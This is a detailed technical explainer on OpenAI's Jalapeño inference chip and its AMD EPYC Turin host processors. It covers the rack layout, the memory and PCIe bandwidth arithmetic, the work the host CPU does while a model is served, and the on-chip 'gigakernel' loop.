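# OpenAI's Jalapeño AI chips and their AMD EPYC "Turin" host processors

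## What is Jalapeño, what is a host CPU, and what did OpenAI say?

Jalapeño is a processor for running large language models, and the first that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has designed for itself. OpenAI and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled it on 24 June 2026. Like most AI chips in data centres, it needs an ordinary server processor, called the host CPU, to start it, load programs and data onto it, and connect it to the rest of the data centre. OpenAI chose AMD's fifth-generation server processor, the EPYC "Turin", as the host CPU. OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called the choice pragmatic and said that a competing Nvidia processor, Vera, was somewhat behind in maturity, the technology site Tom's Hardware reported on 2 October 2026.

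### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes a 6,000-word lease into ChatGPT and asks which clauses would let the tenant leave early. Producing the answer is inference, which means running a model that is already trained. Training uses large amounts of text to adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Before the model can process the lease, software splits it into tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. The lease comes to about 8,000 tokens, and a thorough answer might add 1,000 more.

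The request arrives over the network at a host CPU, a general-purpose chip that is good at running an operating system and switching between many small, different tasks. It is poor at most of the work here, which is trillions of near-identical multiplications. Those go to an accelerator, a chip with many arithmetic units working in parallel. Most accelerators in use are GPUs, which began as graphics chips and, as All About Circuits points out, also handle jobs as different as 3D rendering and scientific simulation. Jalapeño is an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC), so its designers could leave out whatever language models do not need.

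The term "application-specific" can mislead, because Jalapeño's application is broad. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) reject the common description of Jalapeño as a chip for OpenAI's models only. They visited OpenAI's lab and watched the chip run DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.5, two models from Chinese companies, and OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS. OpenAI had also used its coding agent, Codex, to port the video game Doom to the chip.

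Inference on the lease has two phases, and OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) explains why they strain different parts of a chip. In prefill, the accelerator processes the prompt. All 8,000 tokens are available from the start, so it can work on many at once, and speed is limited by how fast it can calculate. In decode, it generates the answer token by token. Each new token depends on the one before, so the work cannot run in parallel in the same way, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token. Speed then depends mostly on how fast the memory can deliver the weights.

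During decode, the system stores the intermediate results for every token so far in the KV cache (for "keys" and "values", the two kinds of result it holds). Without the cache, decode would be far slower still, because the system would have to reprocess the whole lease for each word of the answer. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. If the user later asks a second question about the same lease, a system that has kept the cache can skip most of the prefill.

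Weights and KV cache both need fast memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips in the same package as the processor. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*, Jalapeño has 216 GB of the latest type, HBM4, which can deliver up to 15.4 terabytes a second. At that rate, the chip could read its entire memory in about 14 milliseconds. A trillion-parameter model, stored compactly, takes up about half a terabyte, according to the same article. Its weights alone would therefore need three Jalapeño chips, which is why accelerators work in groups with fast links between them.

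The host CPU has its own memory, ordinary DRAM. Host memory is cheaper per gigabyte than HBM and easier to expand, but the accelerator has to reach it over a much slower connection, PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and the devices attached to it. Jalapeño uses fifth-generation PCIe, as Shan and colleagues report. Even a full-width link of that generation, with 16 lanes, carries only about 64 GB a second in each direction, so moving 216 GB across it would take more than three seconds. Data that the chip needs for every token therefore has to be in HBM. Host memory suits data that can wait, such as the cached lease of a user who has stepped away.

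OpenAI tested Jalapeño on InferenceX, a public benchmark from SemiAnalysis, with requests of nominally 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the same size as the lease example. With DeepSeek R1, the quickest complete response took 1.65 seconds, and the shortest gap between tokens was 1.43 milliseconds. A thousand such gaps take roughly 1.4 seconds, so if both figures come from the same setting, about 0.2 seconds remain for prefill and everything else, including whatever the host has to do before the answer can start.

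Host processors come in two main families, which differ in their instruction set, the basic commands that the hardware can execute. Turin belongs to the x86 family, which AMD shares with Intel, while Vera belongs to the Arm family. Developers have to build a program for one or the other, so an operator that moves from x86 to Arm has to rebuild and retest its software. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* (2026) reported that Nvidia presented the chip at its GTC conference in San Jose. Nvidia pairs Vera with its own GPUs but decided to sell it "standalone" as well. In TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new Vera CPU will be a competitor to AMD EPYC*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes this as a first for the company. Without a standalone Vera, a company with its own accelerator could hardly have considered Nvidia as a supplier of host CPUs.

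### Who makes the chip, and for whom

Ho told the podcaster Ben Lorica that the project took shape when Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart and looked for ways to make inference cheaper. They talked to several chip startups before turning to him, according to *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip* (Lorica, 2026). Ho came from Google, where he had helped build several generations of the TPU, the company's in-house AI chip, according to his speaker biography, *Richard Ho* (Optica). TechSpot reported that his early design team had 40 people.

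By October 2024, news of OpenAI's work with Broadcom and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was moving both companies' shares. Fortune (2024) described the work as part of an effort to secure a steady supply of chips and contain rising costs, and noted that OpenAI had also recently decided to use AMD's chips alongside Nvidia's. AMD was thus a supplier to OpenAI well before outsiders knew which processor would host Jalapeño. On 13 October 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the formal partnership with Broadcom, which included PCIe products and network equipment, though OpenAI did not specify which products.

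OpenAI's June announcement (2026) sets out a fairly clear division of labour. OpenAI designed the architecture, drawing on what it knew about its own models and the software that serves them. Broadcom turned that design into silicon that a factory can make, and it supplies the chips for the network between accelerators. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, provides the boards and racks and assembles the whole system. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) that a company that wants to lead in AI "should not rely on some other third-party GPU". OpenAI has partly followed that advice for the accelerator, but it uses a third party's host CPU, and its public statements give no sign that it ever planned otherwise.

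Ho and two colleagues, Ravi Narayanaswami and Chris Leary, presented the details in August at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covered the talk live. The chip's package is rated at 700 watts, and its peak speed is 13.4 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers and 3.4 quadrillion on eight-bit numbers. The four-bit format partly explains why Jalapeño is for inference. Training changes a model's weights in very small steps, and many of them are lost to rounding in a four-bit number, which can take only 16 values. Tom's Hardware therefore doubts that the format would be enough for training.

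OpenAI therefore still needs other companies' accelerators. In Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), Ho counted Nvidia, AMD and the startup Cerebras among OpenAI's sources of computing power alongside Jalapeño, and OpenAI has said it will keep using Nvidia's chips for both inference and training. OpenAI does not sell its own accelerators. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* calls the chip "captive silicon", the industry's term for a chip that a company makes only for itself. On 28 September, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use* that OpenAI did not rule out a wider rollout but expected to have its "hands full" for a long time. Because the chip is for internal use, OpenAI could pick one host and write its software for that alone, whereas a company that sells accelerators has to support whatever servers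 its customers own.

### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI has emphasized how quickly it developed Jalapeño. In its June announcement, it said it took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, the point at which engineers hand the finished design to the factory, and suggested that no advanced high-performance chip of this kind had been developed faster. Shan and colleagues give about 16 months for what seems to be the same period. Lorica said at the start of his interview with Ho that he had heard nine, 16 and 19 months.

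The nine-month and 16-month figures are compatible because they start from different events. Shan and colleagues count from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. According to ServeTheHome, the nine months that OpenAI presented at Hot Chips start from the initial RTL (register-transfer level), a description of the circuits in a programming-like language that software then converts into a physical layout. Counting back nine months from November 2025 would put the initial RTL at about February 2025. By then OpenAI had been hiring for more than half a year, and OpenAI dates the architectural concept to late 2024 in its own timeline.

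Sixteen months is a better measure than nine of how long OpenAI took to go from no chip team to a finished design, and it is still very short. The nine months cover the period when, according to OpenAI, its own models sped up the work by trying out implementations and shortening the cycle of design, measurement and verification. Lorica's introduction says more cautiously that AI helped compress "parts of" the development cycle.

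A summary line at the top of the June announcement describes Jalapeño as going "from design to production in nine months". This is an overstatement, because a tape-out is not volume production. It is followed by the first samples, testing and often a corrected version of the chip. Shan and colleagues saw results from the first version of the silicon in August 2026, when a second was already in the factory, and they expect output to increase gradually over 2027. They also give nine months as the time between the tape-out and those August results, which is easy to confuse with the nine months in the announcement.

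### What Ho said about Turin and Vera

*OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* (Roach, 2026), published on 2 October, gives its two main points in the headline: Jalapeño chips use Turin CPUs as hosts, and Nvidia's standalone Vera is "a little bit behind… on that maturity level", in the words of Richard Ho, OpenAI's VP of Hardware. The subheading adds that Ho called the choice of Turin "pragmatic", but mistakenly gives his first name as Robert. He is named as Richard on OpenAI's forum site (OpenAI, 2026) and in *OpenAI Jalapeño design interview transcript* (Roach and Ahmed, 2026), a long interview that Tom's Hardware published four days before the report.

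In the Vera quotation, the word "standalone" limits Ho's comment to Vera as a separate product, which is how OpenAI would have had to buy it, so the comment doesn't apply to Vera inside Nvidia's own systems. The headline also joins two fragments of a sentence with an ellipsis, and "that maturity level" refers to something Ho had said earlier. He may have meant the maturity of the silicon, the software written for it, or the experience of the companies that build servers around it. Only the last would fit closely with his other reasons.

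IT Home, a Chinese technology site, published a fuller version of those reasons in a summary of the interview a day later. The summary, which appeared on the portal Sina as *OpenAI自研Jalapeño ASIC量产部署，因“务实”选择AMD Turin主机* (2026), paraphrases Ho in Chinese and doesn't give his exact words. According to this summary, Ho said that Turin performs strongly and already meets all of Jalapeño's needs, and that OpenAI's partners have long experience with the platform, which helps speed up deployment.

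Ho connected the choice to two principles the team had adopted at the design stage: reduce the project's risk and get the system into use quickly. He said OpenAI wanted to stay aggressive on performance and cost, but the platform had to fit the way the project already made engineering decisions, so that the whole project stayed under control. This suggests that OpenAI was willing to take risks on the accelerator, where a new design could give it an advantage, but saw no reason to take them on the host. Those priorities are unsurprising for a team that had gone from its first hires to a tape-out in 16 months.

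According to IT Home, Ho argued that Turin meets every need and that partners already have experience with the platform. He did not make the stronger claim that Turin is a better processor than Vera, and he cited no test comparing the two and no difference in price. He also did not mention that Turin is an x86 processor and Vera is an Arm one, although partners' experience with a platform would presumably include the software they have already built for it.

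IT Home also reported that Jalapeño is for internal use only, that OpenAI has no current plan to sell it, and that Ho did not rule out a wider role if resources allow. The article's headline refers to "mass-production deployment" (量产部署), but its text describes OpenAI deploying the chips internally, alongside Turin hosts with 1.5 TB of memory. The text is safer to rely on, because in late August OpenAI was still planning to begin deployment by the end of the year, and Axios reported that the company expected only a limited number of systems in 2026.

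Shan and colleagues had already identified the host on 25 August, more than five weeks before Roach's article. They described the machines that sit beside Jalapeño, each with two "Turin-class" EPYC processors and the same 1.5 TB of memory. Ho later added the explanation.

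## How are the chips and their hosts put together?

A Jalapeño system fills two side-by-side racks. One holds the accelerators and the switches that connect them, and the other holds only host machines. OpenAI called this a "host and accelerator rack pair" at Hot Chips, ServeTheHome reported. Most public information about the inside of the racks comes from Shan and colleagues.

### Sixteen host trays, sixteen ASIC trays

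OpenAI named the trays after curries. The host rack contains 16 host trays, called Katsu. The neighbouring ASIC rack contains eight switch trays, called Chana, and 16 ASIC trays, called Vindaloo, each with eight Jalapeño chips. Each host tray serves one ASIC tray through eight external PCIe cables, which run horizontally across the front of the racks. These are direct-attach copper cables, which carry electrical signals from end to end, so they need no optical parts.

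According to Shan and colleagues, each host tray has two "Turin-class" EPYC processors, host memory, a few solid-state drives and two 200 Gb/s network ports. The ports connect the tray to the front-end network, which links it to the rest of the data centre and would carry users' prompts and the answers. The accelerators exchange data with each other over a separate network.

A rack pair therefore has 32 host CPUs for 128 accelerators, or one for every four. This ratio is only a rough guide to the general-purpose computing power available to each accelerator, because "Turin-class" covers a wide range of processors. The smallest Turin has eight cores, and a presentation by AMD (2026) puts the maximum at 192. Each Jalapeño chip could therefore have from two to 48 host CPU cores, depending on which model OpenAI bought.

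A language model can run across several pairs of ASIC and host trays. OpenAI's engineers first ran models across eight chips, the number in one ASIC tray. Eight days later they had a version running across 32, Shan and colleagues report. Thirty-two chips fill four ASIC trays, so running that version would also take four host trays, with eight CPUs between them.

### Does the 1.5 TB belong to a tray or to a CPU?

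The published descriptions all give 1.5 TB of host memory, but there is some doubt about whether that is per tray or per rack. Shan and colleagues write that each host contains "two Turin-class AMD EPYC CPUs with 1.5TB of DRAM", then list the drives and end the sentence with "per rack". They must have meant "per tray", which fits the whole list. If the figures were per rack, each tray would have 96 GB of memory, and 16 separate machines would have to share four drives.

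The phrase could still mean 1.5 TB for each CPU, which would give a tray 3 TB. The hardware allows either amount. Turin has 12 memory channels, the parallel connections between a processor and its memory modules, and server builders usually put at least one module on each channel to get full speed. With one 64 GB module per channel, two CPUs have 24 modules and a total of 1,536 GB (1.5 TB). With 128 GB modules, each CPU would have 1,536 GB. Both module sizes are common in servers.

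The wording suggests that the 1.5 TB figure is more likely per tray. In the sentence by Shan and colleagues, the host contains the CPUs, the memory and the drives, and the drives clearly belong to the whole machine. The Chinese summary on Sina likewise describes Turin hosts "equipped with" 1.5 TB, using a word (主机) that normally means a complete computer. This adds only a little support, because the summary is based on Roach's article, whose headline uses "hosts" for the CPUs themselves. The calculations below use 1.5 TB per tray.

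Whether the 1.5 TB is per tray or per CPU determines if a host has less or more memory than the accelerators it serves. OpenAI's slides, as reproduced by ServeTheHome, list 216 gibibytes (GiB) of HBM per Jalapeño chip, so the eight chips in an ASIC tray have 1,728 GiB. The 1,536 GB in a host tray is really 1,536 GiB, because memory makers count in gibibytes, which are about 7% larger than decimal gigabytes, even when they print "GB" on the label. If the 1.5 TB is per tray, the host has about 11% less memory than its accelerators and couldn't hold a full copy of their contents. If it is per CPU, the host has 78% more.

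The figures scale up as follows, if every ASIC rack comes with its own host rack. One tebibyte (TiB) is 1,024 GiB.

| | One host tray and its ASIC tray | One rack pair | 16 rack pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño chips | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
| Turin CPUs | 2 | 32 | 512 |
| External PCIe cables | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
| HBM | 1.7 TiB | 27 TiB | 432 TiB |
| Host memory, at 1.5 TB per tray | 1.5 TiB | 24 TiB | 384 TiB |

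OpenAI can join up to 16 ASIC racks into one accelerator network. Tom's Hardware calls this a "16-rack pod", but it takes up 32 racks including the host racks.

### From HBM to the host

A Jalapeño chip can get data from its own HBM, from other Jalapeño chips or from its host. The HBM is by far the fastest source, at 15.4 TB/s. OpenAI paired each of the chip's 64 groups of cores with its own slice of the HBM, according to Tom's Hardware. If the bandwidth is divided evenly, each slice provides about 240 GB/s. Data in the nearest slice travels a shorter distance across the chip to reach a core.

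A chip can send data at 600 GB/s to other chips in its own rack and at 200 GB/s over the network that joins the 16 racks.

The speed of the PCIe 5.0 link to the host depends on its number of lanes, which Shan and colleagues don't give. Accelerators normally use 16, and the figures here are based on the assumption that Jalapeño does too. Each lane carries 32 Gb/s, the rate that AMD lists for Turin, and the link sends 130 bits for every 128 bits of data, so 16 lanes carry about 63 GB/s in each direction. Packet headers reduce this slightly. If OpenAI used eight lanes per chip, the link would carry half as much.

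The table shows how long each path would take to move 216 GiB, enough to fill one chip's HBM. The last row divides a host tray's two front-end ports equally among its eight accelerators.

| Path | Speed per Jalapeño chip | Time to move 216 GiB |
|---|---|---|
| Own HBM | 15.4 TB/s | 15 milliseconds |
| Chips in the same rack | 600 GB/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Chips in other racks | 200 GB/s | 1.2 seconds |
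| Host, over 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0 (assumed) | 63 GB/s | 3.7 seconds |
| Rest of the data centre, equal share | 6.25 GB/s | 37 seconds |

HBM is thus about 240 times as fast as the link to the host. That link is in turn ten times as fast as a chip's share of the front-end network, so data already in host memory can reach the accelerator much sooner than data from elsewhere in the building. The host's memory shouldn't slow the transfer, because twelve channels of DDR5, the type of DRAM that Turin uses, can deliver more than 500 GB/s, and the four accelerators on each CPU could take in about 250 GB/s between them.

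### Are there enough lanes?

A two-socket Turin server can supply the 128 lanes that eight 16-lane links need. Each processor has 128 lanes, but some must connect the two processors. Four links between the sockets use 64 lanes on each processor, leaving a total of 128 for devices. Three links leave 160 lanes for devices.

The accelerators alone would use all 128 lanes of the first option, leaving none for the network ports and drives. A 200 Gb/s port needs eight lanes of PCIe 5.0, and a solid-state drive typically uses four, so the two ports and four drives that Shan and colleagues list need 32 lanes. That brings the total to 160, exactly what the second option provides. The devices could also be split evenly, with each CPU taking four accelerators, one network port and two drives.

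This exact fit makes 16 lanes per chip plausible but doesn't prove it. OpenAI could have used narrower links, or put a PCIe switch in the tray to share lanes among several devices. Turin also has a few slower lanes that could serve some of the drives. A full-width link to every accelerator would take up most of the two processors' lanes. A host with one Turin would need a switch to provide those links, since the accelerators would use all 128 of its lanes.

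### The network between the accelerators

Jalapeño chips exchange data over the ASIC rack's "scale-up" network, without involving the host CPUs. A scale-up network has links fast enough for many accelerators to work almost as one. This one uses Ethernet and Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch chips, each of which can handle 102.4 Tb/s.

Six of the eight switch trays serve the 128 accelerators in the rack, with one Tomahawk 6 switch in each. Shan and colleagues say that every accelerator connects to all six switches, so any two accelerators in the rack are one switch apart. By their figures, each accelerator sends 4.8 Tb/s (600 GB/s) into this network, or 800 Gb/s to each switch. Together, the 128 accelerators send 102.4 Tb/s to each switch, which is the full capacity of a Tomahawk 6. A larger group would need bigger switches or slower links, and no capacity is left for attaching the hosts.

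They describe 32 lanes "of 800G" on each Jalapeño chip, which would give 25.6 Tb/s, four times the total they report elsewhere. OpenAI said at Hot Chips that the links run at 200 Gb/s, according to Tom's Hardware. At that rate, 32 lanes carry 6.4 Tb/s, or 800 GB/s, which matches the sum of the 600 GB/s and 200 GB/s for the two parts of the network. The 800G probably refers to a port made up of four lanes.

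The remaining two switch trays connect the rack to as many as 15 others. Inside the rack, signals travel over a copper backplane, a fixed set of cables at the back that the trays plug into. Shan and colleagues count 8,192 pairs of copper wires in it. Copper can't carry such fast signals much further than the rack itself, so the two trays that connect racks pass the traffic to transceivers, which turn it into light. Shan and colleagues think the light then passes through an optical circuit switch in each rack. This switch redirects the light without reading the data, so operators can change which racks connect to which without moving fibres.

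OpenAI made the network inside the rack faster because it carries more data. This network handles tensor parallelism, in which several chips each do part of the same multiplication and combine their results many times for every token. Expert parallelism suits models that contain many specialised sub-networks, or "experts", and use only a few for each token. Chips holding different experts exchange less data, and OpenAI designed the slower network for this traffic, ServeTheHome reported.

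Few models today need 2,048 chips just to hold their weights. Shan and colleagues see the large network as a way to prepare for possible future models with 10 to 20 trillion parameters, or with contexts of two to four million tokens. They estimate that scale-up networking makes up only about 10% of the system's cost. At four bits per parameter, even 20 trillion parameters take up about 10 TB, roughly a third of the HBM in one rack. The additional racks would therefore mainly help with long KV caches, serving many users at once, and speed.

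OpenAI also tries to keep data off the network by running prefill and decode on the same chips. Many operators run the two phases on separate groups of accelerators so that they can tune each group for its phase. But the system then has to send the whole KV cache from one group to the other after prefill, and if the balance of work changes, one group may sit idle while requests wait for the other. OpenAI says that running both phases on the same chips keeps the cache local, and that the large network keeps a whole workload inside one connected system. This arrangement also means that every ASIC tray does the same kind of work, so one host tray design can serve all of them.

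### Why give the hosts their own rack?

Many AI servers put the host CPUs in the same tray as the accelerators, which shortens the connection and avoids external cables. OpenAI uses a different layout, which Shan and colleagues describe without giving a reason for it, so its advantages have to be inferred from the hardware.

The hosts probably sit in a separate rack mainly because the ASIC rack is short of space. It already holds 24 trays, and adding 16 host trays would bring the total to 40. Even if each tray were only one unit high, they would nearly fill a standard rack, which holds roughly 42 to 48 units and also needs room for power supplies. OpenAI could have combined hosts and accelerators in taller trays, but fewer of those would fit. The copper backplane limits the fast network to a single rack, so any accelerator moved out would leave the group of 128. A PCIe link to a host is much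 slower and easier to extend into the next rack. Moving the hosts out also leaves more of the ASIC rack's power and cooling for the accelerators.

Repairs should also be easier. A host rack contains 384 memory modules, 24 per tray, plus drives and network cards, and some of these parts will fail. A technician can replace one without opening a tray of Jalapeño chips. But the chips can't work normally while their host is out, so a broken host tray takes eight accelerators, a sixteenth of the rack, out of service. Shan and colleagues mention that OpenAI invested in tray-level redundancy, which may help the rest of the rack keep running.

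Separate trays also make it easier to change the host later. AMD has already introduced Turin's successor, "Venice", and newer versions of PCIe still work with older devices, so OpenAI could design a new host tray and test its software on it without changing the accelerators, switches or backplane. It could do the same with Vera, but would also have to rebuild its host software for Arm. Existing hosts might also serve the second generation of OpenAI's accelerator, which the company says is "deep in development", if the connections stay compatible. Richard Ho did not give any of this as a reason for choosing Turin, but it makes the choice easier to reverse and so less risky.

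The most visible drawback is the cabling. A rack pair needs 128 external PCIe cables with 256 plugs, any of which can work loose or fail. If the racks arrive separately, someone has to connect all the cables on site, while OpenAI, according to Shan and colleagues, is trying to shorten the time between a rack's arrival at the loading dock and its installation. Because the cables run across the front, a technician probably has to unplug eight of them before pulling out a tray.

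The second rack also takes up floor space, but this matters less to OpenAI than it might to others. Shan and colleagues say that electrical power, rather than floor space or money, currently limits the company's data centres.

The host rack has to stand right next to the accelerators it serves, because PCIe 5.0 signals weaken quickly in copper and need extra electronics to restore them beyond a couple of metres. The cable itself adds little delay. A signal takes about five nanoseconds to travel a metre of copper, so a two-metre cable adds about ten. Even the 1.43-millisecond gap between tokens in OpenAI's DeepSeek R1 test is more than 100,000 times as long.

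## What does the host CPU do while a model runs?

In most systems that serve language models, the host CPU prepares each request, takes part in producing every token and sends the answer back. The software that does this can add a lot of delay, while the cable between the host and its accelerators adds almost none. OpenAI has moved much of the per-token work onto the Jalapeño chip, so Jalapeño probably needs less from its host during decode than a GPU does, but the host still has to prepare requests and send back answers.

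OpenAI has published little about its serving program, which is called Teacup, according to Shan and colleagues. This section describes the steps in vLLM and similar open-source programs, which researchers have measured closely. OpenAI may run some of the early steps on other servers before a request reaches a Turin host.

### From the prompt to the first kernel

The earlier lease example, with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, starts as an ordinary web request. The CPU takes little time to accept the connection, read the message and add it to a queue.

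Next, a tokenizer on the CPU splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time this takes grows in proportion to the length of the text and can reach seconds for a million tokens. At that rate, the lease would take perhaps a few tens of milliseconds. The accelerator can't start on the lease until the CPU has finished, so it sits idle unless it has other users' requests to process.

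If the user asks a second question about the lease, the CPU's share of the work goes up. The accelerator can skip most of the prefill by using the KV cache, but vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have to tokenize the whole conversation again before looking it up in the cache. Chung and colleagues tested this by adding 256 new tokens to cached conversations of up to 102,400 tokens. With long conversations and large batches, tokenizing took up to roughly 80% of the time to the first token.

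A scheduler, also on the CPU, then groups the lease with other requests. Accelerators serve many users in one batch because each decode step reads the model's weights from memory, and applying them to 20 conversations takes little longer than applying them to one. The scheduler can also split a long prompt into chunks so that other users' answers don't stall while the accelerator processes the lease.

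The scheduler reserves space for the KV cache too. The cache is in HBM, but the CPU keeps the table that records which blocks of memory belong to which conversation. The accelerator needs an up-to-date table for every step, so it waits if the CPU is late.

Finally, the CPU launches the work. A program that runs on an accelerator is called a kernel, and a GPU normally starts one only when the host sends a command. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) found that on Nvidia's H100, even an empty kernel started about 4.7 microseconds after the CPU's call. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model, needed about 850 kernels per token. OLMoE, a small model with many experts, needed about 9,300, mostly because it repeats the same few small kernels for routing and for its experts. At 4.7 microseconds each, the launches alone add up to 4 milliseconds per token for Llama and 44 for OLMoE.

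Vellaisamy and colleagues took these measurements in a mode where the CPU launches every kernel separately. Production systems usually record the whole sequence of kernels once, as a "CUDA graph", and replay it with a single launch. This removes most of the launch overhead, but the CPU still has to launch the graph at every step.

### Once more for every token

After prefill, the accelerator calculates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next and usually picks one itself. The CPU then checks whether that token ends the answer or completes a request to use a tool. It removes finished conversations from the batch, adds new ones, updates the table of cache blocks and launches the next step. It also turns the new token into text and sends it to the user. For the lease, this cycle repeats about 1,000 times.

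Updating the batch and launching the next step can hold up the accelerator. Sending text to the user rarely does, because the next step doesn't depend on it. Delays are worse when several accelerators share a model, because they have to combine partial results many times per token. Chung and colleagues explain that if the CPU launches work on one of eight GPUs a millisecond late, the other seven wait for that millisecond.

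The CPU also handles faults. If an accelerator stops responding, software on the host has to detect the failure, reset the chip, reload its part of the model and rerun the affected requests. Such faults are rare, but recovery is slow because refilling a chip's memory over PCIe takes seconds.

Newer serving programs hide much of the per-token work by preparing the next step while the accelerator is still busy with the current one. *KernelSight-LM*, a simulator of GPU inference, has a formula for what remains visible. Leaving out the small cost of each launch, *KernelSight-LM* (2026) gives the length of a step as roughly:

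step time = accelerator time + overlapped host work that outlasts it + host work that cannot overlap

With measured kernel times, the full formula reproduced vLLM's real speed to within about 2%. It also explains why a host that was fast enough for one accelerator may be too slow for the next. Suppose the CPU does one millisecond of overlapped work per step. That adds no delay if the accelerator takes six milliseconds, but a new accelerator that finishes in 0.7 milliseconds has to wait 0.3 milliseconds at every step.

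### What happens when the CPU falls behind

Chung and colleagues measured how a shortage of CPU cores affects vLLM. They ran three models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on four and eight H100 GPUs with Intel Xeon hosts, and varied the number of cores vLLM could use from one more than the number of GPUs to eight per GPU. They timed a request of 2,800 tokens while background requests of up to 114,000 tokens kept the system busy.

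With plenty of CPU cores, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times sooner than with the smallest allocation. With some of the smallest allocations, no token arrived within 200 seconds. In a detailed test on four GPUs, the time for each GPU calculation changed by less than 1% between six cores and 32. But with six cores, the operations in which GPUs combine their results took about 3.5 times as long, because some GPUs were waiting for others to start.

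A faster tokenizer let a four-GPU system with too few cores handle a load that had previously overwhelmed it, but the first token still took more than twice as long as with enough cores, and the system failed again at a higher load. Adding cores is a cheap remedy. Chung and colleagues calculate that 16 more virtual cores would add about 1.5% to the price of renting an eight-GPU server from Amazon.

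Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues (2026), in *Blink*, kept the number of cores fixed and served Llama 3 8B on one H100 while a file-compression program ran on the same host. At the heaviest setting, output fell from 7,475 tokens a second to 1,961. The 99th-percentile wait for a first token, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed, rose from 0.15 seconds to 21 seconds. Reserving six cores for vLLM helped more than any other single remedy, but the system still completed 17% fewer requests than without the compression program, because the two programs shared the processor's cache and memory bandwidth.

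The CPU's single-core speed can matter too. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared an H100 system with an H200 system whose Xeon was newer and slightly faster per core. The two GPUs belong to the same generation, and the H200 ran at a clock speed about 10% lower in this test. The H200 system still spent 10% to 29% less time on host work, and its total latency was up to 14% lower. The test used small models and launched every kernel separately, so the gain in a well-tuned production system would be smaller.

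The shortages in the first two studies were deliberate. Chung and colleagues found that jobs that occupy a whole server seldom lack cores and that shortages mostly affect users who rent part of one. A Jalapeño host serves only its own eight chips, so OpenAI can avoid a shortage by buying a large enough processor and keeping other programs off it. Even with enough cores, the accelerator still waits for the CPU at every step, and that wait matters more as the accelerator gets faster.

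### The gigakernel

The host CPU loads the model and starts a single, continuously running kernel, which OpenAI's engineers call a "gigakernel". Shan and colleagues write that it "loops on-device to reduce CPU overhead", and TechInsights reports that it contains the entire inference loop. The chip runs through the model's layers, produces a token and moves on to the next without waiting for another kernel launch.

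The benefit depends on how short each step is. If the host added 0.1 milliseconds to each 1.43-millisecond step in OpenAI's DeepSeek R1 test, a step would take 1.53 milliseconds, and the chip would spend 6.5% of its time waiting. Across a rack of 128 chips, that is like losing about eight chips, or one ASIC tray's worth. The 1,000-token answer about the lease would take a tenth of a second longer.

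The same 0.1-millisecond delay would matter much less on the GB300, the Nvidia system in OpenAI's comparison. Its fastest time per token was 5.90 milliseconds, so the delay would take up only 1.7% of each step. On Jalapeño running the smaller GPT-OSS model, which took 0.69 milliseconds per token, the delay would take up almost 13%. All these timings come from settings chosen for the fastest possible answer. When a chip serves many users at once, each step takes longer, so the same delay takes up a smaller share of it.

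A delay of 0.1 milliseconds is realistic for a host that launches each pass separately. Siavashi and colleagues found that launching a CUDA graph from the host took 11 to 17 microseconds, about 1% of a 1.43-millisecond step. But OpenAI plans to use speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. ServeTheHome reported that the example in OpenAI's Hot Chips talk has seven passes of the draft model for every pass of the large one. Eight launches at 11 to 17 microseconds each take 0.09 to 0.14 milliseconds in total. The draft passes are also very short, so the host can do little of its work while they run.

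The host could not launch every kernel separately at this speed. At 4.7 microseconds per launch, it could start only about 300 kernels in 1.43 milliseconds, but even Llama 3.2 1B needs 850 per token.

Hazy Research, a group at Stanford, used this approach before OpenAI, building "megakernels" that run a whole model on Nvidia GPUs as one program. The group's *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (2025) argues that software inside a single kernel can handle the complicated coordination that a production service needs, which other systems leave to a sequence of separate kernels.

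Blink, a system built by Siavashi and colleagues, is the closest published parallel to what OpenAI describes. Its host CPU does no work once the model is loaded. Instead, a small program that runs permanently on the GPU does the scheduling. It looks for new requests in a list in GPU memory, adds them to the batch, manages the KV cache and starts each step. A network card with its own Arm cores tokenizes the prompts, writes them directly into that list and collects the answers.

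To isolate the effect of moving the scheduler, Siavashi and colleagues ran Qwen3 32B on an H100 with the scheduler first on the CPU and then on the GPU, keeping the scheduling rules the same. The CPU version took 1.16 to 1.70 times as long to finish the same work, and the gap was largest when the answers were short.

It isn't clear whether OpenAI goes as far as Blink. A loop that produces tokens still needs something to add new requests to the batch and find room for their caches, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the chip or the host does this. TechInsights writes of "minimizing CPU involvement", which suggests that some remains. Jalapeño has general-purpose cores that could do this scheduling. OpenAI also wrote its serving software from scratch, so it didn't have to restructure an existing program around a long-running kernel, which Chung and colleagues consider a drawback of such kernels.

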